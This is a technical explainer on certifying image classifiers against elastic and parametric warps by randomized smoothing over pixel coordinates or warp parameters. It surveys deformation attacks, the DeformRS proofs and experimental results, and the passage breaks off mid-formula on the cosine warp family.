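# Certifying image classifiers against elastic warps by smoothing over displacement fields

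## Image warps, displacement fields and randomized smoothing

An image classifier is a program, today almost always a neural network, that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list. The label should stay the same when the picture bends a little, as when a photographed page curls or a handwritten digit varies from one writer to the next. But it often changes, and researchers have built warps that people can hardly see but that turn a correct label into a wrong one.

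A certificate for an image is a proven guarantee that no warp up to a stated size can change the classifier's answer. There are two main ways to get one for warps that bend an image smoothly. The first, a form of randomized smoothing, averages the classifier's answers over random displacements of the pixel coordinates. The second computes the lowest and highest value that each pixel can take under any allowed warp and carries those bounds through the network. Both start from the same description of a warp.

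### Displacement fields and interpolation

A digital image x gives a value to every point of a grid: one number per pixel in a grey picture, three in a colour one. A displacement field v gives every pixel p a two-component vector v(p). At p, the warped image takes the value that the original has at p + v(p):

warped image at p = x(p + v(p))

The vector v(p) points from pixel p of the new picture to the place in the old picture where p gets its value. If v(p) = (1, 0) everywhere, each pixel takes the value of its right-hand neighbour, and the picture moves one pixel to the left.

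The point p + v(p) rarely lands exactly on the grid, so a warp also needs a rule for computing values between pixels. The usual rule is bilinear interpolation, a weighted average of the four surrounding pixels in which nearer pixels count for more. *Best Practices for Convolutional Neural Networks Applied to Visual Document Analysis* (Simard, Steinkraus and Platt, 2003) gives an example in which the pixel at (0, 0) has the displacement (1.75, −0.5). The four pixels around the landing point have grey levels 3 at (1, 0), 7 at (2, 0), 5 at (1, −1) and 9 at (2, −1). Interpolating horizontally gives 3 + 0.75 × 4 = 6 for the upper pair and 5 + 0.75 × 4 = 8 for the lower pair. The landing point is halfway between the two rows, so the new grey level is 7.

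### How large is a warp?

The size of a displacement field can be measured in several sensible ways, and the choice greatly affects how useful a certificate is. The field norm is the Euclidean (l2) length of the whole field, which is the square root of the sum of the squared components of every pixel's vector. The maximum displacement is the length of the longest single vector. Alaifari, Alberti and Gauksson (2018) write it as the T-norm of the field in *ADef*. A T-norm of 1 means that no pixel's sampling point moves by more than one grid step.

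Neither number measures smoothness. If every pixel moves by up to one step in its own random direction, the maximum displacement is still only 1, but the picture breaks up into visible speckle. *Efficient Certification of Spatial Robustness* (Ruoss, Baader and colleagues, 2021) therefore adds a flow limit γ, the most that either component of the displacement may differ between a pixel and any of its four neighbours.

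Two simple fields on a 32 by 32 image (1,024 pixels) show how much the measures can differ. The third row of the table is the first field scaled down.

| Warp | Field norm | Maximum displacement | Smallest flow limit that allows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every pixel moves one step to the side | √1024 = 32 | 1 | 0 |
| One pixel moves one step to the side, the rest stay | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Every pixel moves 1/32 of a step to the side | 1 | 0.031 | 0 |

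(The shift needs a background value at one edge, where it reads from outside the picture. Alaifari and colleagues and Ruoss and colleagues leave out fields that do this.)

The first two warps have the same maximum displacement, but the shift has a field norm 32 times larger, although a person would call it the milder change, if they noticed it at all. A guarantee for every field of norm up to 1 covers moving one pixel by a full step, but covers shifting the whole picture by only 1/32 of a step. The gap widens with resolution, since the field norm of a one-step shift is the square root of the number of pixels. The field norm also depends on the units. *DeformRS* (Alfarra, Bibi and colleagues, 2021), the main work on smoothing over coordinates, rescales every image so that its sides run from −1 to 1. One step on a 32 by 32 image is then about 0.06, and the one-step shift has a field norm of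 about 2.

All of these numbers measure the displacement field, not the distance between images. As Alaifari and colleagues point out, two fields of different size can produce exactly the same warped image. For example, moving the sampling points within a patch of plain sky leaves the image unchanged.

### What makes a warp elastic

An elastic warp is a non-rigid warp whose displacements vary smoothly from pixel to pixel. Rotations, shifts and scalings also have smooth displacement fields, but a few numbers determine each of them, whereas an elastic warp can stretch one corner of an image and squeeze another. The usual method for generating a random elastic warp comes from Simard and colleagues, who wanted extra training images of handwritten digits and thought of the distortions as uncontrolled oscillations of the hand muscles, damped by inertia. They draw both components of every pixel's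 displacement independently between −1 and 1, then blur the two maps with a Gaussian filter and multiply them by a factor that sets the warp's strength.

The type of warp depends on the width of the blur. With almost no blur, neighbouring pixels move independently and the image turns to noise. A very wide blur makes all the vectors nearly equal, so the warp is just a shift. A somewhat narrower blur produces a warp close to an affine map (a combination of shifting, rotating, scaling and shearing). Elastic warps come from widths between the noisy and near-affine cases. On digits of 29 by 29 pixels, the best settings were a blur of 4 pixels and a factor of 34.

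The typical displacement follows from those settings if the factor multiplies the blurred map directly, as it still does in *Unlocking Robust Semantic Segmentation Performance via Label-only Elastic Deformations* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2025). A blur of 4 pixels averages roughly 200 independent values, which shrinks a typical component from 0.58 to 0.04, and the factor of 34 brings it back up to about 1.4 pixels. Two neighbouring pixels then typically differ by about 0.24 in each component. Without the blur, but with the same typical displacement, they would differ by about 2, so "smooth" here means that differences between neighbours are about eight times smaller.

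Simard and colleagues trained a convolutional network, which scans an image with small filters, on MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits. Its error rate was 0.6% when they trained it with affine distortions and 0.4% with elastic ones. People can easily read digits warped in these ways, and a network trained on them classifies new handwriting more accurately. Random warps are a mild test, though, because an attacker would choose the worst one.

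### Attacks by deformation

In 2018 two groups showed how to find warps that make a network misclassify an image. Both assumed full access to the network, including its gradients, which give the rate at which each output changes with each pixel value.

In *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples*, Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2018) treat the two displacement components of every pixel as unknowns and minimise a sum of two terms. The first is small once the network scores the attacker's chosen wrong label above all others. The second adds up the differences between neighbouring displacement vectors, which penalises abrupt changes in the field. On three MNIST networks, the attack succeeded on at least 99.95% of images. On CIFAR-10, a set of 32 by 32 colour photographs in ten classes, it succeeded on 99.56% against one network and 98.84% against a much larger one.

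Xiao and colleagues also tested whether people notice the warps. They showed 93 online workers an original photograph and its warped version side by side for two seconds and asked which looked more realistic. The workers picked the warped one in 47.01% of trials, compared with the 50% expected if the two were indistinguishable. Although the workers had only two seconds to look, the result suggests that the warps do not visibly damage the images.

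ADef, the method of Alaifari and colleagues, goes at it more directly. Let f be the score of some wrong label minus the score of the right one, which is negative as long as the network is correct. Moving a pixel's sampling point changes its value by the local slope of the image times the displacement, and the change in value alters f at the rate that the network's gradient gives. Multiply the two and the result is a field D that records how strongly f responds to moving each pixel. To first order, the field with the smallest l2 norm that lifts f to zero is

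v = −f · D / (sum of |D(p)|² over all pixels).

ADef smooths this field with a Gaussian filter, rescales it so that it still solves the linear equation, warps the image, and repeats until the predicted label changes. The formula for the displacements includes the image gradient, so they concentrate along edges and vanish in flat regions.

Alaifari and colleagues counted a success only when the maximum displacement stayed within 3 pixels. ADef succeeded on 99.85% and 99.51% of correctly classified images for two MNIST networks. On ImageNet photographs, it succeeded on 98.94% for Inception-v3 and 99.78% for ResNet-101. The maximum displacement averaged 1.1 to 1.2 pixels on the MNIST digits and about 0.6 pixels on the photographs, which were 299 and 224 pixels wide.

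The two papers disagree somewhat on how well adversarial training, the usual defence against pixel tampering, protects against warps. This training feeds a network attacked images while it learns. Xiao and colleagues trained MNIST networks on images with altered pixel values, which held two standard pixel attacks to success rates of 9% or less, but their own warps still succeeded on 28% to 50% of images. Alaifari and colleagues found that similar training cut ADef's success rate to 6.67% on one network and 20.35% on the other. The second network has the same design as one that Xiao and colleagues tested, on which their warps succeeded 28.13% of the time after the same kind of training. The comparison is rough because the groups trained their networks separately and the attacks have different goals and limits. But it does show the problem with judging a defence by the attacks it survives,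 since a low success rate may only mean that the attacker's search was poor. Ruoss and colleagues give this as their reason for wanting proofs, and recall that several defences which had withstood strong attacks later fell to better ones.

Recent deformation attacks mostly use fewer free parameters than a field with one vector per pixel. *SRAW-Attack* (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) moves nine control points on radar images of military vehicles and fills in the rest of the field with a smooth spline. It lets the background move further than the target and fools eight networks on an average of 78.62% of images. *When Surfaces Lie* (Hu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) imitates creases in cloth or paper. It builds a wrinkled height map, uses the map's slopes as the displacement field and searches over a few wrinkle settings with a genetic algorithm, which needs no access to gradients. The resulting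 images also degraded captions and answers from vision-language models. The method changes brightness slightly as well, so not all of the effect comes from the warp.

A smooth displacement field can still change what an image means, which is why every certificate limits the size of the warp. *AutoFFS* (Friedrich, Bieder and colleagues, 2026) uses the methods of a warp attack to plan facial feminization surgery. It deforms skulls from magnetic resonance scans through a three-dimensional lattice of control points until a group of networks changes its classification from male to female. Two other networks, not used in the search, then changed their classification of every test scan, compared with about 71% of scans when the search used a single network. Robustness to this warp would be undesirable, because the warp is meant to change what a person sees and a classifier that kept its original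 label would be wrong.

### Randomized smoothing

The most scalable way of proving robustness was developed for a different threat, small additions to pixel values. Take any classifier f, the base classifier. Add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel of x, ask f for a label, and imagine doing so over and over. The smoothed classifier g returns the label that f gives most often:

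g(x) = the label c for which the probability that f(x + ε) = c is largest, with ε drawn from N(0, σ²I).

Say that this top label has probability pA and that no other label has more than pB. Write Φ for the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and Φ⁻¹ for its inverse. Then g returns the same label for x + δ, whatever the added pattern δ, as long as the l2 length of δ is below

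R = (σ/2) (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

R is the certified radius. The result in this form goes back to Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), and *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations* (Niazi, Anani and colleagues, 2026) still builds on it.

The proof is geometric. Adding δ to the image moves the centre of the noise cloud by δ, and if δ is short compared with σ, the old and new clouds largely overlap. Among all regions of image space that hold probability pA before the move, the one that loses the most is a half-space whose boundary is perpendicular to δ, with the cloud moving towards that boundary. The top label's probability can therefore drop no lower than Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ). By the same reasoning, a rival label's probability can rise to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + ‖δ‖/σ). Setting the two equal and solving for ‖δ‖ gives R. The proof doesn't depend on the internals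 of f, so it applies to a network of any size or design. Other noise distributions give guarantees over differently shaped sets of δ. With uniform noise between −λ and λ on every pixel, the answer is fixed for all δ whose absolute entries sum to at most λ(pA − pB).

The procedure estimates pA by sampling, because computing it exactly is infeasible for a real network. Alfarra and colleagues use the customary settings, drawing 100 noisy copies of the image to pick the likely top label, then 100,000 fresh copies to count how often the base classifier returns it. A standard binomial test converts this count into a lower bound on pA that is wrong with probability at most 0.001. The other labels together have probability at most 1 − pA, so this value can replace pB, and the radius simplifies to σΦ⁻¹(pA), with the lower bound used for pA. If the bound does not exceed one half, the procedure abstains.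 With σ = 0.5, a lower bound of 0.9 gives a radius of 0.64 and a bound of 0.99 gives 1.16.

Sampling also limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 copies receive the same label, the lower bound is 0.99993 and the radius cannot exceed 3.81σ. With the 100 copies that Niazi and colleagues use in their main experiments, the limit is 1.50σ. Because the certificate relies on sampling, it has up to one chance in a thousand of being wrong for a given image. It applies to the smoothed classifier, whose output must also be estimated by sampling, and gives no guarantee for the base classifier.

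To compare methods, researchers report certified accuracy at radius R, which is the share of test images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least R. Both conditions matter, since a classifier that gave every image the same label would have huge radii but few correct answers. If 900 of 1,000 images are labeled correctly and 600 of those have a certified radius of 0.5 or more, certified accuracy at 0.5 is 60%. Certified accuracy never increases as R grows.

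### Why pixel certificates do little for warps

A certificate for pixel changes covers very few warps in practice, even though every warp changes pixel values. The theorem applies to additive perturbations, as *Position* (2025) makes explicit in reviewing the method. It measures a perturbation by its length in pixel values, and a barely visible warp can be very large by that measure.

Suppose a 32 by 32 greyscale image, with values from 0 to 1, is black on the left half and white on the right. Shifting it by one pixel changes one column of 32 pixels from black to white or from white to black, so the l2 length of the change is √32, about 5.7. With σ = 0.5 and 100,000 samples, the largest radius the procedure can certify is 1.9. To reach 5.7, the noise would need a standard deviation of about 1.5, which is 1.5 times the full range from black to white, and the base classifier would have to recognise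 the noisy image almost every time. This image has only one edge. In an image of alternating black and white vertical stripes, each one pixel wide, the same shift would change every pixel, and the l2 length would be 32.

Pixel noise can cover very small movements. Shifting the same edge by a tenth of a pixel changes each pixel in the column by 0.1 and the image by 0.57 in ℓ2 norm, which σ = 0.5 covers once pA reaches about 0.87. The attacks need larger changes than this. The largest pixel change in ADef's warps averaged 0.19 to 0.20 on ImageNet, whereas studies of pixel attacks on such photographs usually limit the change to 2/255, or 0.008. On the digits, the largest change averaged about 0.75.

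Increasing the noise does not solve the problem. Niazi and colleagues added equal noise to all pixels for a network that detects whether a face is smiling and had not been trained on noisy images. Its certified accuracy fell from 93% at σ = 0.02 to 45% at σ = 0.5, no better than guessing. Training on noisy images helps, but the mismatch that Niazi and colleagues describe remains. Noise that is equal in all directions gives a guarantee that is equal in all directions, and most directions in pixel space lead to static that no camera or bending page would produce.

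Zhang and colleagues tested smoothing with pixel noise against their radar warps, as a practical defence without a certificate. It lowered the attack's success rate on one network from 81.73% to 79.65%. The same defence lowered the success rate of a standard pixel attack by about as much, from 79.13% to 77.04%. Since their smoothing was weak against both attacks, the test is little evidence that pixel noise fails against warps in particular. The arithmetic of the shifted edge is a better argument for that.

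The proof of the radius R does not depend on the noisy numbers being pixel values, so Alfarra and colleagues add the noise to the pixels' coordinates instead of their values and interpret R as a limit on the displacement field. Ruoss and colleagues still work with pixel values, but they replace the ball of additive changes with bounds on the values each pixel can take under a limited, smooth warp.

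## The case for certifying every displacement field

Most certificates for warps assume a template, such as rotation or rotation followed by shearing, and prove that no angle up to some limit changes the classifier's answer. A short list of templates can't cover elastic warps, because a page can curl and a pen can wobble in too many ways. DeformRS-VF (for "vector field"), the first of two methods that Alfarra and colleagues present in DeformRS, needs no template. For each image, it computes a bound, and the classifier's answer stays the same under every displacement field whose norm is below that bound, whether the field rotates the picture, ripples it or twists one corner.

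They saw two problems with earlier certificates. Methods that analyze the network's internals had to solve a linear or mixed-integer program for each image, which limited them to small networks and small images. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, wrote that exact methods could handle networks with at most about 100,000 activations, the intermediate values that a network computes. Methods based on smoothing scaled to large networks, but each handled only single transformations, such as translation, or a class of transformations with convenient algebra. Only Ruoss and colleagues had a certificate for smooth displacement fields in general, and it used the first, slower kind of method.

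DeformRS-VF is still distinctive in having no template. In a November 2026 review of the field, Niazi and colleagues class DeformRS among transformation-specific certificates, which they describe as restricted to changes fixed in advance. That description fits DeformRS's second method, which smooths over a few warp parameters, but not DeformRS-VF. *Interpretable but Fragile* (2026) also uses randomized smoothing for geometric changes, but it smooths over the perturbation spaces of an image generator, so its guarantee applies only to changes the generator can make.

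### Averaging over coordinates

Let p stand for the whole grid of pixel coordinates, and let I(x, q) be the image that results when each pixel takes its value from the point that q assigns to it, with interpolation between pixels. With no displacement, I(x, p) is just x. The coordinate-smoothed classifier is

ĝ(x, p) = E[f(I(x, p + ε))].

Here ε contains a separate random vector for each pixel, and E is the average over draws of ε. The base classifier f returns a score for each class, and the scores sum to one. In practice f returns a single label, which is equivalent to a score of one for that label and zero for the rest. Each entry of ĝ is then the probability that f returns the corresponding label under the noise.

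To draw one sample for a 32 by 32 image, the procedure picks 2,048 random numbers, two for each of the 1,024 pixels. It moves each sampling point by its own pair, interpolates the new image and passes it to the network. Neighbouring pixels move independently, so the noise is not smooth. At the lowest noise level that Alfarra and colleagues use on CIFAR-10, a pixel takes its value from a point about two pixels away on average, and the picture looks as if seen through frosted glass.

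This noise damages some images much less than pixel noise. Interpolation only blends values that the image already has, so a patch of plain sky stays plain. On the half-black, half-white image from the previous section, coordinate noise of 1.6 pixels only creates a ragged strip a few pixels wide where the halves meet. The noise damages fine texture more, because the details are smaller than the displacements.

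### The two guarantees

Suppose the top class has smoothed score pA and no other class has more than pB. Add a displacement field ψ to the coordinates, so that the classifier averages around p + ψ instead of p. Alfarra and colleagues prove that the top class stays the same in two cases:

- with uniform noise between −λ and λ on every coordinate, if the absolute values of all the components of ψ add up to less than λ(pA − pB);
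- with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, if the field norm of ψ is less than (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

These are the formulas for pixel noise with displacements in place of pixel changes. (The smoothed classifier still holds the original image while ψ moves the points at which it samples that image. Whether the guarantee carries over to a picture that someone warped beforehand is a separate matter, and a later section takes it up.)

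The uniform guarantee is the weaker of the two for fields that move many pixels. Its radius limits the sum of the absolute values of all the displacement components, and it can never exceed λ, however confident the classifier is. If λ is 1.6 pixels and the scores are 0.9 and 0.1, the sum over all 2,048 components is limited to 1.28 pixels. With the same scores, Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1.6 pixels gives a radius of 2.05 in the field norm. A field's norm is never larger than the sum of its absolute components, so the Gaussian certificate here covers every field that the uniform one does, and many more. Alfarra and colleagues use Gaussian noise in their experiments on general fields.

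Neither formula depends on the shape of ψ. The field may be smooth or may tear the picture apart, and it may be zero outside one patch. Alfarra and colleagues mention that the theorem covers the rotation of a patch inside an otherwise still image. Template methods for whole-image rotation cannot represent this. Mixtures need no extra work. If someone tilts the picture slightly and also bends one corner, only the norm of the combined field matters.

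### Why the guarantees hold

The proof has three steps, and the first has nothing to do with images. A function is L-Lipschitz if its value changes by at most L times the distance moved. Suppose that every class score is L-Lipschitz in the coordinates. Moving them by ψ then lowers the top score by at most L‖ψ‖ and raises any rival by at most L‖ψ‖, where ‖ψ‖ is the length of ψ in whichever norm is in use. The top class keeps its lead as long as

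pA − L‖ψ‖ > pB + L‖ψ‖, which means ‖ψ‖ < (pA − pB)/(2L).

Any Lipschitz classifier can therefore be certified, and a smaller Lipschitz constant L gives a larger radius. This doesn't help with an ordinary network, because either its known Lipschitz constants are enormous or its output is a label that jumps from one value to another.

The second step shows that averaging over noise makes L small. With uniform noise, the smoothed score at p is the average of the base score over a cube centred on p, with sides of length 2λ, in the space of all coordinates. At p + ψ it is the average over a shifted copy of the cube. Shifting by |ψᵢ| along one axis leaves a share |ψᵢ|/(2λ) of the old cube outside the new one. Shifting along all axes leaves at most the sum of these shares outside, which is ‖ψ‖₁/(2λ), where ‖ψ‖₁ is the sum of the absolute components. Base scores lie between 0 and 1, so the two averages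 cannot differ by more than that. The smoothed score is therefore 1/(2λ)-Lipschitz, and substituting L = 1/(2λ) into the first step gives the radius λ(pA − pB). Alfarra and colleagues take the uniform result for additive noise from *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2020), which shows that no larger radius can be certified from the class probabilities alone.

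With Gaussian noise, a Lipschitz constant alone would give a poor certificate. The smoothed score is again Lipschitz, and *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) gives a constant of √(2/π) for noise of standard deviation 1. With scores of 0.99 and 0.01, this constant would give a radius of only 0.61σ. The radius is small because the constant has to allow for the steepest slope the score can have, which occurs when the score is near one half, even though a score close to 0 or 1 can only change slowly.

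The remedy is to stretch the scale with Φ⁻¹, which spreads out the values near 0 and 1. Let h be the smoothed score of one class. Because the Gaussian density is smooth, h has a derivative even though f may not. Its derivative in any unit direction is 1/σ times the average of (base score × Z), where Z is the noise component in that direction divided by σ. Since the base score lies between 0 and 1 and has mean h, this average is largest when the score is 1 for the highest values of Z and 0 elsewhere, and it then equals the normal density at Φ⁻¹(h). The slope of Φ⁻¹ at h is one divided by that density, so Φ⁻¹(h) changes at a rate of at most 1/σ at every point.

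The last step repeats the argument about the lead with Φ⁻¹ of the scores in place of the scores and L = 1/σ, which gives the Gaussian radius. Because Φ⁻¹ is increasing, the class with the highest transformed score also has the highest original score. For scores of 0.99 and 0.01, the radius is 2.33σ, nearly four times the radius from the plain constant.

### The interpolation rule drops out

The proof requires only that, with the image x held fixed, f(I(x, q)) takes a list of coordinates q and returns scores between 0 and 1. It therefore still holds if nearest-neighbour sampling replaces bilinear interpolation, and it allows any rule for points that land outside the image. As with pixel noise, the theorem assumes nothing about f, and DeformRS-VF in effect treats the interpolation as the first layer of f.

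*3DeformRS* (Pérez et al., 2022), which shares two authors with DeformRS, uses this freedom to extend the method to point clouds, the lists of points in space that a laser scanner or depth camera produces. The points have their own coordinates and need no pixel grid, so *3DeformRS* drops the interpolation and keeps the guarantee unchanged.

This generality can make the certificate conservative. Cohen and colleagues also proved that the Gaussian radius R is the largest that can be certified from the class probabilities alone. For any perturbation longer than R, some base classifier with the same probabilities has a smoothed answer that changes. In the warp setting, we also know that the scores depend on the coordinates only through the image they produce. For example, a field that only moves pixels within plain sky is harmless, but it counts against the radius as much as a field of the same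 size that bends the outline of a face. The harmless fields may therefore extend well beyond the certified ball, and a proof that ignores the interpolation and the image cannot certify them.

### The experiment

Alfarra and colleagues tested DeformRS-VF on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with ResNet18, a standard 18-layer network. They trained it for 90 epochs (passes through the training set) on images warped with random fields of the same kind as the smoothing noise. The theorem holds without such training, but the training is needed to get useful radii. Cohen and colleagues explain, for pixel noise, that Gaussian noise in a space with many dimensions is almost never small, so a network trained only on clean images will not have seen anything like the noisy images it must classify during smoothing. Random displacement fields are also large. At a standard deviation of 1.6 pixels, a random field on CIFAR-10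 has a norm of about 72 pixels, while the fields to certify have norms of a few pixels.

They certified each test image with the usual 100 and 100,000 samples, here warped copies, and used bilinear interpolation. They tried five noise levels, from 0.1 to 0.5, in rescaled units of half the picture's width, so noise of 0.1 is 1.6 pixels on the 32-pixel images of CIFAR-10 and 1.4 pixels on the 28-pixel digits of MNIST. A later section compares the noise levels. These are the results at the lowest one:

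| Noise 0.1 | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation in pixels | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Certified accuracy at a field norm of 2 pixels | 90.18% | 69.48% |
| Probability pA needed for that radius | 0.923 | 0.894 |
| Average certified radius in pixels | 4.01 | 3.73 |
| Largest radius that 100,000 samples can certify, in pixels | 5.3 | 6.1 |

The accuracies come from a table in the appendix. The main text agrees with the table on MNIST, at 90%, but gives 60% for CIFAR-10 where the table gives 69.48%. The version published at the AAAI conference in 2022 repeats the 60%. The average certified radius is compatible with either value. Alfarra and colleagues do not explain the difference, but the table's figure is more likely to come straight from the computation, and the 60% may be a slip or a rough reading of the plotted curve.

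Even the higher figure leaves about three in ten CIFAR-10 images without a correct answer certified to 2 pixels. The network has to give the same label to at least 89.4% of the scrambled copies, which is hard for 32-pixel photographs in which an animal's head may be only a few pixels wide. Digits are easier to recognize after scrambling because they are large, simple shapes.

Alfarra and colleagues report a certification time of 9.06 seconds on CIFAR-10, which must be the time for one image. That is about 11,000 passes through the network per second, a reasonable rate for small images on the single graphics card they used. If the 9.06 seconds covered all 10,000 test images, the rate would be over 100 million passes per second. Cohen and colleagues needed 15 seconds per CIFAR-10 image for the same number of samples with a 110-layer network, and *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized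 Smoothing* (2021) also reports about 15 seconds. At 9 seconds per image, certifying the full test set takes roughly 25 hours.

That is slow, but the running time grows only in proportion to the time the network takes for one picture, which is why the method is claimed to scale. On ImageNet, pixel smoothing with a 50-layer network took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds per image. There is less evidence that DeformRS-VF itself scales. The published article plots its certified accuracy only for MNIST and CIFAR-10, and the article's ImageNet results are for warps with a few parameters. The procedure could be run on ImageNet, but it is unclear whether the radii would be large enough to be useful.

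Predicting an image's class with the smoothed classifier can use far fewer samples than certifying a radius. In Cohen and colleagues' pixel-noise experiments on ImageNet, a prediction from 100 samples took 0.15 seconds. The classifier abstained on 12% of images with 100 samples, compared with 1% with 10,000.

### How much a norm of two pixels allows

A field norm of 2 pixels allows one pixel to move by two pixel widths, a 4 by 4 patch by half a width, or a 10 by 10 patch by a fifth of a width. It also allows a 5 by 5 patch to rotate about its centre by up to 11 degrees. A single certificate covers all of these real local changes, wherever the patch lies, which no template for the whole image does.

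Elastic warps move nearly every pixel, so the certified radius allows only a tiny movement per pixel. The training distortions of Simard and colleagues, at about 1.4 steps in each direction on 29 by 29 digits, have a field norm of about 57 pixels. This is fourteen times the average certified radius on MNIST and more than ten times the largest radius the procedure can certify at this noise level. To fit within a norm of 2, the same warp would have to shrink until a typical pixel moved by a twentieth of a step in each direction. People read the full-strength digits without trouble, so the certificate does not cover almost all of the elastic warps one would want a classifier to tolerate.

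Alfarra and colleagues reply that imperceptible warps are worth certifying because attackers use them, citing ADef. This is a sound reason, but the certified radius may be too small even for ADef. If a dozen pixels each move 1.2 steps, about ADef's average maximum on MNIST, the field norm is 4.2, which is already above the average certified radius. The outline of a digit, where ADef concentrates its displacements, has many more than a dozen pixels, though most of them may move less than the maximum. Some attacks therefore probably fall inside the certified ball and others outside. Checking this would require the attacks' field norms, which can't be determined from the maximum displacement alone.

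The same weakness appeared in three dimensions. Pérez and colleagues call independent noise on every coordinate the most general perturbation they consider, but say that the number of dimensions limits it to imperceptible changes. On ModelNet40, a collection of computer-designed objects with 1,024 points each, four networks had average certified radii between 0.07 and 0.10. If a radius of 0.08 is spread evenly over the points, each point can move by 0.0025 units, while the objects are roughly one or two units across.

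Alfarra and colleagues acknowledge that DeformRS-VF certifies fields that are "generally imperceptible", and their sample images of certified warps bear this out. They attribute this to the number of dimensions, since a field has two components for every pixel, or 2,048 on CIFAR-10 and about 100,000 on a 224-pixel photograph. The formula for the radius does not contain that number, but the norm of any warp that moves the whole picture grows with its square root. They regard this as a classical trade-off between how general the family of warps is and how visible the certified warps can be. Their second method covers a narrower family so that it can certify warps people can see.

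## The case for certifying a few warp parameters

Many realistic warps depend on only a few numbers. A tilted camera rotates the whole picture by one angle, and a page that slides under a scanner shifts the picture by two distances. DeformRS-Par, the second method of Alfarra and colleagues, adds random noise to those numbers instead of to the 2,048 coordinates of a 32 by 32 image. Its guarantee covers only warps from a family chosen in advance, but these can include warps that people easily see.

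Shifting a 32 by 32 picture by 2 pixels gives a field norm of 64 pixels, far above the 3.73 pixels that DeformRS-VF certified on average at its lowest noise level. (Alfarra and colleagues make the same comparison, but their formula gives a norm of only 45.) Described by two parameters, the same shift has length 2. A 10-degree rotation has a field norm of about 73 pixels but changes a single parameter by 0.17 radians. With a network trained on rotations, Alfarra and colleagues certified 91.82% of CIFAR-10 images at that angle.

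The attacker in this setting can choose only the parameters. Alfarra and colleagues give as examples attacks that adjust a simulator's settings or the pose of a face.

### Noise on the parameters

Let φ be the list of parameters and v_φ(p) the displacement that they give to pixel p. The parametric smoothed classifier is

g̃_φ(x, p) = E[f(I(x, p + v_{φ+ε}(p)))].

As before, I is the interpolation, but ε now has one entry per parameter. For rotations, the procedure draws a random angle, rotates the whole picture, classifies the result with the base classifier f, and repeats this 100,000 times. A rotated picture is much easier to recognize than one in which every pixel has moved independently.

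Alfarra and colleagues show, as a corollary of their theorem for general fields, that the same two radii hold when the parameters change from φ to φ + ξ. ‖ξ‖₁ can be up to λ(pA − pB) with uniform noise, and ‖ξ‖₂ can be up to (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)) with Gaussian noise.

The proof takes one line because only the variable changes. The earlier argument works for a score between 0 and 1 that depends on a list of numbers with noise added, whether the list holds 2,048 coordinates or one angle. The rule that turns an angle into a displacement field counts as another layer of f, like the interpolation, and need not be linear. As with DeformRS-VF, the classifier has the original image throughout.

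Having few parameters keeps the noise small relative to the largest radius that can be certified. A Gaussian draw with d entries has a typical length of √d × σ, but 100,000 samples cannot certify a radius above 3.8σ, whatever d is.

| What the noise acts on | Number of parameters | Typical length of a random draw |
|---|---|---|
| Shift | 2 | 1.4σ |
| Affine map | 6 | 2.4σ |
| Cosine field, 2 by 2 window | 8 | 2.8σ |
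| Cosine field, 4 by 4 window | 32 | 5.7σ |
| Every coordinate of a 32 by 32 image | 2,048 | 45σ |

With eight parameters or fewer, the certified ball can include warps larger than the typical random warp that the network has to classify. If those random warps are visible, many of the certified ones are too. With noise on every coordinate, the certified fields are at most one-twelfth the size of the noise.

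In their study of point clouds, Pérez and colleagues found that certified accuracy fell faster for families of transformations with more parameters. They also mention an earlier attempt to certify such transformations by adding independent noise to every point. It worked poorly, and they blame the choice of what to add noise to rather than smoothing itself.

The certified radius depends on which parameters are included as well as how many, because when one ball covers several parameters, the most sensitive of them can limit the whole certificate. For PointNet, an early network for point clouds, the average certified radius was 0.06 for three-dimensional affine maps, which have 12 parameters, and 0.13 for affine maps without translation. PointNet's radius for translations alone was only 0.07, so its sensitivity to translation probably reduced the affine radius. CurveNet had a radius of 1.32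 for translations, and its affine radius was 0.26 with or without translation.

### Shifts, rotations, scalings and affine maps

Let the coordinates n and m run from −1 to 1 along the two sides of the picture, with the origin at its centre. Alfarra and colleagues write the displacement at (n, m) as follows:

| Family | Parameters | Displacement along n | Displacement along m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | t₁, t₂ | t₁ | t₂ |
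| Rotation | θ | n(cos θ − 1) − m sin θ | n sin θ + m(cos θ − 1) |
| Scaling | α | (α − 1)n | (α − 1)m |
| Affine | a, b, c, d, e, f | an + bm + e | cn + dm + f |

The formulas move the sampling points, so the picture moves the opposite way. With α = 1.2, the sampling points spread out by 20% and the picture shrinks. The affine family contains the other three. For instance, setting a = d = cos θ − 1, b = −sin θ, c = sin θ and e = f = 0 gives a rotation.

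Rotation and scaling get uniform noise because their parameters have natural limits. Angles beyond half a turn repeat earlier ones, and a negative scale factor would turn the picture upside down. Uniform noise stays inside a fixed range, whereas Gaussian noise occasionally exceeds any limit. Its main drawback, a radius that limits the sum of all the absolute changes, also disappears when there is only one parameter. (If the noise covers the full circle, the average is the same whatever the starting angle, so the answer can't change under any rotation. The formula then understates the guarantee.)

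Shifts and affine entries can take any value, so they get Gaussian noise. The certified radius limits the Euclidean length of the parameter vector, which for a shift is the distance moved, regardless of direction.

The drawback is limited coverage. Alfarra and colleagues train each network on random warps from the family they are going to certify, and a certificate for rotations guarantees nothing about shifts. None of the four families includes warps that bend straight lines.

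### The cosine family

For warps beyond affine maps, Alfarra and colleagues use the discrete cosine transform, which also underlies JPEG compression. It rewrites a grid of numbers as a weighted sum of cosine patterns. The horizontal displacements of all the pixels form one such grid and the vertical displacements form another. If s and t run from 0 to 1 across and down the picture, the horizontal displacement is

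u(s, t) = sum over i and j of wᵢ wⱼ cᵢⱼ cos(πis) cos(πjt).

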